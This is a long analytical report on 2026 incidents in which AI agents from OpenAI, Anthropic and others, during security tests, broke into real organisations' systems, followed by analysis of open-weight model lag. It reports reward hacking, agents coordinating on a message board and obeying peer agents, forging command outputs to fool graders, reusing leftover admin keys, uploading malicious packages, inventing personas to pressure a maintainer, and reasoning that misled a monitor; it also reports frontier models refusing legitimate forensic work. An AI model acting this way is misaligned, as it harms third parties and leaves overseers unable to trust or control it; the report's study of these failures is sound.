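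On 27 June, the on-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that the run need not stop. Missing communication doesn't explain that advice. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The company admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) centres on this admission. But OpenAI needed little hindsight by 27 June. The 54 days mostly reflect how long it took to make a decision about what it had observed.

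OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Reward hacking, and tasks with no solution

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Reward hacking means earning credit in a way the developer did not intend. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. In an OpenAI experiment from a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and repeatedly collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

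Recent cases are more elaborate. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score, so training reinforced the behavior. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its controls had no setting for that. It took over the machine it was running on, changed the time and also received credit. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the experimental model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on.

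Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, honest work succeeds with probability $p$, and cheating succeeds with probability $q$. Training favours cheating whenever $q > p$. On an impossible task $p$ is zero, so training favours any cheat that sometimes works. OpenAI's remedy is to give partial credit $s$ to an agent that stops and reports that the task is broken. Stopping beats cheating if $s > q$. But $s$ must also be lower than $p$ on tasks that are hard but possible, or the model will learn to give up on those too. If cheating on broken tasks works more often than honest work on hard ones, no single value of $s$ meets both conditions, and the grader has to identify which tasks are broken.

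OpenAI did not know that about ExploitGym. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and an agent that has solved its task has less reason to ask for help. Still, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind. If they are right, models had already produced correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks.

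Agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow.

The last two patterns reinforced each other. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes that some of them carried the habit over to settings without the tool. It recorded a sharp rise in serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, during the same training run. On the board, agents then took instructions from strangers. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

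Some agents did refuse. One described the break-in on the board as "clearly unethical" and left, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI takes this as a sign that some ethical limits still worked.

The technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept, because most of the conditions existed by design or by default. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to collaborate, it had given thousands of agents access to the same store, and the test contained many tasks that nobody had solved. Agents had also been setting up message boards in several places since May, including the German wiki. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are another reason to doubt that the case was unique.

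OpenAI's stronger defence is that its products have protections that the test lacked. In an experiment after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company also calculates that its current monitoring of models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. However, OpenAI had improved that monitoring by studying this incident, so the calculation doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch something unfamiliar.

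### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In six days inside OpenAI, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This differs from OpenAI's early explanation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym that broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers. But the agents already had the answers, because within hours of the new board's creation they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper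 on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way.

The investigators tested this on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An automated analysis found that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, though most showed some interest in both. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. In its August account, OpenAI moved closer to the investigators' explanation. It still called looking up solutions online a primary driver, but acknowledged that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the flag. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

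Hiding the answers better would help prevent similar incidents if agents were only trying to get answers. But agents trying to find out how their work will be judged have a reason to attack whatever judges it, including the systems a developer relies on to supervise them.

The outside findings on ethics are also bleaker. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or wrong, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined the attack. One agent reasoned that the break-in was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

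OpenAI writes that none of the agents' manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had replaced a command's genuine output with a false one. OpenAI may mean that its graders and monitors use different records, or that no agent altered an entry after it was recorded. The false outputs were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the automatic scorer. They very rarely wrote about deceiving people. Even so, it looks sensible for companies to check machines directly in their own tests, as the Toronto worm team did, instead of trusting logs.

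The assessors describe the limits of their work at length. They agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information, though they report that no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions except where noted. They could not run the experimental model. The transcripts were so long that they relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

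A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contains almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning, and that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly routine.

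### How far the agents got from OpenAI's control

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the one in *The Missing Boundary*, control was lost by 26 May at the latest, because agents had by then taken unauthorised actions with outside effects and no safeguard had interrupted them. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which it was not. Hugging Face reported that a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed, and it found no tampering with the public models on its site. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident is a deviation, as a misplaced purchase would be, but it looks more like an early warning.

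No weights are known to have left OpenAI. The agents used outside computers to relay commands and store files, but the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so the company could end the agents by stopping the runs. By 23 July it had shut down the family of models and locked away their weights, but on 29 July staff found one more version of a related model still running.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and did not behave as though they wanted to keep running outside. Some gave up their own chance of passing by ending their runs early to collect information for the others. When Hugging Face replaced its logins, one agent concluded that a server was probably overloaded and decided to wait. This fits METR's finding from June that agents are weak at anticipating an adversary. The attack had already faded before the logins were replaced, because a large share of the agents stopped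 at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped them, but do not know what it was.

The agents were better at preserving their shared work. An agent nearing the end of its budget passed its notes to another with the same task and more time. On the German wiki, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ". At OpenAI, agents created administrator accounts in the store, and responders removed 22 of them on 20 July. The day before, agents running on a different experimental model had found keys left behind by earlier ones and used them to regain administrator access. Control over a group of agents can weaken even if each one ends on schedule, because later agents can use the tools that earlier ones left behind.

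The evidence that the agents did not seek independence has one gap. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, as agreed, so OpenAI has given the only public account of the period when the agents had their deepest access to its systems.

### Was it a warning shot?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. A warning shot in this sense reveals a danger before it does serious harm, and early enough for people to respond.

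The phrase fits when applied to the security of test environments. The harm was limited, and the incident showed that agents could combine unknown weaknesses in several systems before their developer noticed. Experts learned less from it about hacking ability. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by an author familiar with ExploitGym, argues that the attack required no leap beyond what GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could already do. The surprise was what a large group of agents would do together without instructions.

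The incident is a much weaker warning about AI that seeks freedom. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes it as a failure of safeguards in a research setup, not a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. That is fair about the agents' aims, but the setup is less reassuring, because companies test their strongest models before anyone else has them and sometimes remove the safeguards to do so. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

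The phrase also puts the warning in the wrong month. OpenAI received warnings on 26 May and 27 June, before the agents' activity had harmed Hugging Face, and the harm in July resulted from its failure to act on them. It later responded more seriously, pausing reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But these steps were voluntary, and OpenAI alone decided when they were sufficient. In September it released Astra, a new model from the same family as the one whose agents had reused the abandoned keys on 19 July. OpenAI says that the two models' later training differed and that Astra was not behind the Hugging Face attack.

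Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". One reason to take this seriously is how much the July agents revealed. They posted their plans on a board that investigators could copy, and wrote out their motives step by step. Agents that planned the same attack without writing so much down would leave far less evidence.

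## Anthropic's four incidents, and those at Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. It began going through the records on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. A fourth came to light in August. In all four cases, the model could already reach the internet from its test environment, so it did not have to break out.

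### An open connection that nobody knew about

All four incidents happened during exercises built for Anthropic by Irregular, a company that makes security tests. Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, and was given no limits on where it could look. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the configuration, and the machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company realised this until July. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the tests.

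The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for ending the task. It tried to quit seven more times, but also kept looking for other ways to finish. It broke into an outside party's machine, which it thought was part of the exercise, and read one person's private information.

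Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's name almost matched the fictional target's. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it. It downloaded users' records and, in one run, deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

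The fourth model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. No one at Anthropic or Irregular intervened in any of them.

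### Six to eight months to find the first one

The July search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Two of the three organisations it identified had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

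Anthropic gives only the months in which the first incident happened and was discovered, so the delay was between 182 and 242 days. The earliest of the other three incidents dates from April, and its delay was 85 to 114 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its own agents. The evidence was in Anthropic's own records, and staff needed about a day to find the first three incidents once they looked, so the delays were not due to clever concealment by the models.

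### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model (a harness is the software around a model). This was a reasonable first reading, because security exercises often include realistic details, and someone told that a network is sealed may well assume that whatever they find on it is part of the exercise.

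By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both its security and its models, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 9 September it admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it keep going. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

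Several experiments on the Mythos 5 run led to this change. Anthropic first showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. So the model could recognise the evidence, but stopped doing so once it had a plan.

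Anthropic then restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of re-runs. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour.

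Only a blunt line describing a server as live on the public internet kept the model from ever uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of re-runs. Reminders about the limits of the task soon lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

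In July Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop, the one encouraging case, as a reason for cautious optimism. The same method weakened that reason, because when staff restarted the run just before the decision, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its choices depend heavily on earlier ones, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

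Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 said its surroundings were simulated, the tools found a sign that it was treating them as real. This is weak evidence, because the tools sometimes produce explanations with no basis in the model's activity.

The biased reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to review its models' records. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack, but that monitoring works by reading agents' reasoning, so this result is a reason to treat the claim with caution.

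### Re-running the exercise with newer models

Restarting from an old record can give misleading results, because the model inherits another model's decisions. Anthropic therefore built new simulations and ran eight models through them from the beginning. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Another set was made up of programming and data tasks that an agent could not complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

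| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in about 80% of its runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic presents this as progress. The two newer models did improve on Mythos 5, but they did no better in this exercise than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real targets. The other tasks show a clearer improvement. In those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, which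 Anthropic describes as the model most likely to try.

Anthropic doubts that these rates carry over to the real world. An AI auditor ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The messages from simulated people may have revealed this, because an AI had written them.

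A low rate of severely harmful actions in simulation is not very reassuring either. Opus 4.7 took such an action in only 22% of simulated runs, but it attacked a real company four times.

### The UK's open-internet test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, though it did not involve the false instruction about internet access. AISI had deliberately let the agents go online so they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, so AISI took three days to detect them, compared with months at Anthropic.

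AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

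Anthropic reported in its September assessment that in its four incidents Claude never tried to hide its actions or work with other agents. The assessment did not cover AISI's test, in which an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after its code was publicly challenged. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents were therefore not the only ones to coordinate in this way, although the coordination in AISI's test was on a far smaller scale.

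AISI blamed its own set-up as well as the models. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

In October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from a point shortly before the attack, Mythos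 5 attacked in 83% of re-runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they had recognised the test.

### Meta, Google and the question of a fluke

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has also disclosed unwanted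 behaviour by its agents.

Agents from several leading developers, not only OpenAI, have reached real systems they had no permission to enter. By May 2026 METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks, The Decoder reports. The break-ins that summer happened in different ways. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown weakness, while Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open. Companies also found more incidents because they started looking after July, so the cluster is weak evidence of how fast the problem is growing.

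### Set-up or model?

Anthropic's four incidents required a human mistake. The company believes none of them would have happened if Irregular's environment had been sealed, and it is almost certainly right. Small changes to the instructions would also have helped. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model quit within four steps of losing its target in every re-run. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every re-run that included a clear message forbidding access.

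But the mistake does not explain why models behaved differently in the same situation. In re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading its package, Mythos 5 declined to continue only about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 declined every time. The AISI case is also evidence against the operational explanation, since nobody had told those agents that they had no internet access.

If the trouble lies mainly in the test set-up, then sealed environments, clear limits and solvable tasks should largely end it. If it lies in the model, similar behaviour could appear outside tests, wherever an agent meets a task it cannot finish and a boundary nobody has spelled out. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything and its products have further safeguards. Its own sandbox tests give some reason to doubt that, because Mythos 5 tried to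 cross the boundary in 59% of them even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

The model's faults were also partly the result of a human decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

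Training can also make a model much more likely to attack. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face situation. It attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models attacked.

Three kinds of evidence would help decide between the readings. One is a proper test of what Mythos 5 does when it knows its target is real, because the existing results conflict. Anthropic found that a blunt statement stopped the upload. AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic's statement came just before the model acted and its own reminders faded within three steps. Running both kinds of warning in both tests would test this explanation.

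Another missing figure is how often agents overstep in everyday work, when the task is broken and nobody is trying to provoke them. The scan of 481 million transcripts doesn't measure this. It looked for signs of internet access, so it would miss an agent that exceeded its permissions inside its user's own systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, as a stopgap, treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. That seems wise, given how often Mythos 5's output did so wrongly.

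The last is an outside investigation that can trace the behaviour to particular training exercises. Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming a misconfigured test, which makes its shift towards blaming its models more credible. AISI was investigating a failure in its own test. METR has no such stake in either incident, and its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, while the outside investigators at OpenAI had six days.

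METR appears to have published no findings from this investigation by early December 2026. Its report of 5 November on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) does not supply such findings either. It is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it asked for no redactions.

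## Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their agents' break-ins by stopping the runs, because the models never left computers that the companies controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power on the day of release. Publication is also the fastest way for a model to leave its developer's control, since no agent has to break into anything and no thief has to get past security. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. The file is about 5.6 terabytes, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from ITHome. Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can download it in about twelve and a half hours.

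A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, though some models have few to remove. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

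A regulator can still fine the developer or order websites to stop hosting the file, but neither step affects the copies that people already have.

### Three months behind, or seven

Governments and defenders have some time before a dangerous ability appears in a downloadable model. AISI calls this preparation time, because people with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses.

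Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took the score $s$ of the best open-weight model on a given day $t$, and looked up the first day $t_c(s)$ on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well. The lag is

$$L(t) = t - t_c(s).$$

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. None had appeared by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days. If a developer published a new model every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind on release, the average lag would be 114 days.

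Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined hacking ability alone. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference is due to timing, since GLM-5.3 came out in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only after Epoch AI published its figure. But the skill being tested probably matters more. In ITHome's list of scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 20.7% and Astra gets 42.4%.

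The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3, released in July, was at least four months behind and probably six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Raschka's method gives 95 days for the same model. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026.

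| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best at each time since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
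| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Raschka's figures count only models that the public could use, so open-weight models are further behind the strongest unreleased models than the figures show. Mowshowitz adds that each month of lag now represents more progress than it used to.

It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by its tests the gap has since narrowed. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could widen to nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and American developers are making it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a technique called distillation.

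### A rule that covers only closed models

Suppose a law makes closed developers wait $d$ months before they offer a dangerous new ability to the public, but does not restrict open-weight models. If open developers work independently and normally reach the same ability $L$ months after closed ones, the public gets it within $L$ months, however large $d$ is.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to selected companies so that they could repair their software first. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people worry about open ones, but the scores that ITHome lists also put GLM-5.3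 close to Mythos Preview's published result on this benchmark. At least by this measure, an ability that Anthropic had limited to selected companies was available for anyone to download within about four months.

Open developers may not be fully independent, though. Many observers believe that distillation explains much of the progress of Chinese models, which several Chinese developers deny, and Mowshowitz thinks that Kimi K3 owes something to Claude. Nobody can distil a model that they cannot use. If a fraction $\varphi$ of the legal delay passes on to open developers, their model arrives after $L + \varphi d$ months, and the public gets the ability after

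$$T = \min(d,\; L + \varphi d).$$

A twelve-month legal delay would then have these effects:

| Normal gap, $L$ | No dependence ($\varphi = 0$) | Half the delay passes on ($\varphi = 0.5$) | Full dependence ($\varphi = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 12 months | 12 months |

No reliable estimate of $\varphi$ exists, and $\varphi$ probably varies by ability. But the table suggests that a rule covering only closed models would still achieve a delay of at least a few months, and perhaps most of the intended delay.

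Defenders can use those months. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, reprints a summary of a paper on 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview. These firms later disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese firms. The gain was about 40% against 26 large firms from outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have already differed from other firms.

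A rule limited to closed developers would also have applied to the companies behind the summer's break-ins, which happened while closed developers were testing their own models. Its main drawback is that customers may move to models that nobody monitors, and a customer whom OpenAI turns away has a good, much cheaper substitute. Mediafax describes tests from November 2026 in which the evaluation company Vals set models to break into simulated company networks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol restricted to approved customers met about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. One attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

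One country also could not close the gap by restricting its own open-weight developers. Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. If the US government had banned American companies from publishing weights, the best downloadable model in the world would have been the same.

### The computers a model needs

Downloaded weights are of little use without enough memory to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces the total to 1.4 terabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. ITHome concludes that a single consumer machine has practically no chance of running the model, since a good gaming card holds a few dozen gigabytes. A data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the compressed version.

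Needing such a server shuts out hobbyists more than companies, governments or well-funded criminals, who can rent one. An attacker with one server can also run only a limited number of agents at a time, while OpenAI had enough hardware for about 1,200 of them to use a single message board.

The hardware requirement falls quickly as small models improve. Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index in August 2026. GLM-5.2, which came out in June and has 753 billion parameters, scored 53. Within about two months, a model one twenty-eighth of the size had nearly matched one of the strongest open-weight models. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen 3.8 takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

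Adding those two months to Epoch AI's average four-month gap suggests that models running on a home computer can match the general ability of the best closed model after about half a year. This estimate is rough, because one index score can hide large weaknesses in a small model. It is consistent with an earlier finding from August 2025, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

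### Openness and Hugging Face's emergency

There are still several reasons to want open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds them, lists scientific understanding, commercial competition, and the fear that a few companies will control the technology. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings without the developer's permission, and AISI's transparency team depends on this for some of its safety research. Users can keep their data on their own computers and rely on a model that its developer cannot change or retire. Competition also lowers prices, which benefits attackers as much as defenders. A simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

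The July intrusion provides the most concrete case for openness. To investigate it, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to go through the log of the agents' actions, and it first tried frontier models from commercial providers. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

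Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen login details had to leave the company. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company relied on a Chinese model to investigate an attack by an American model.

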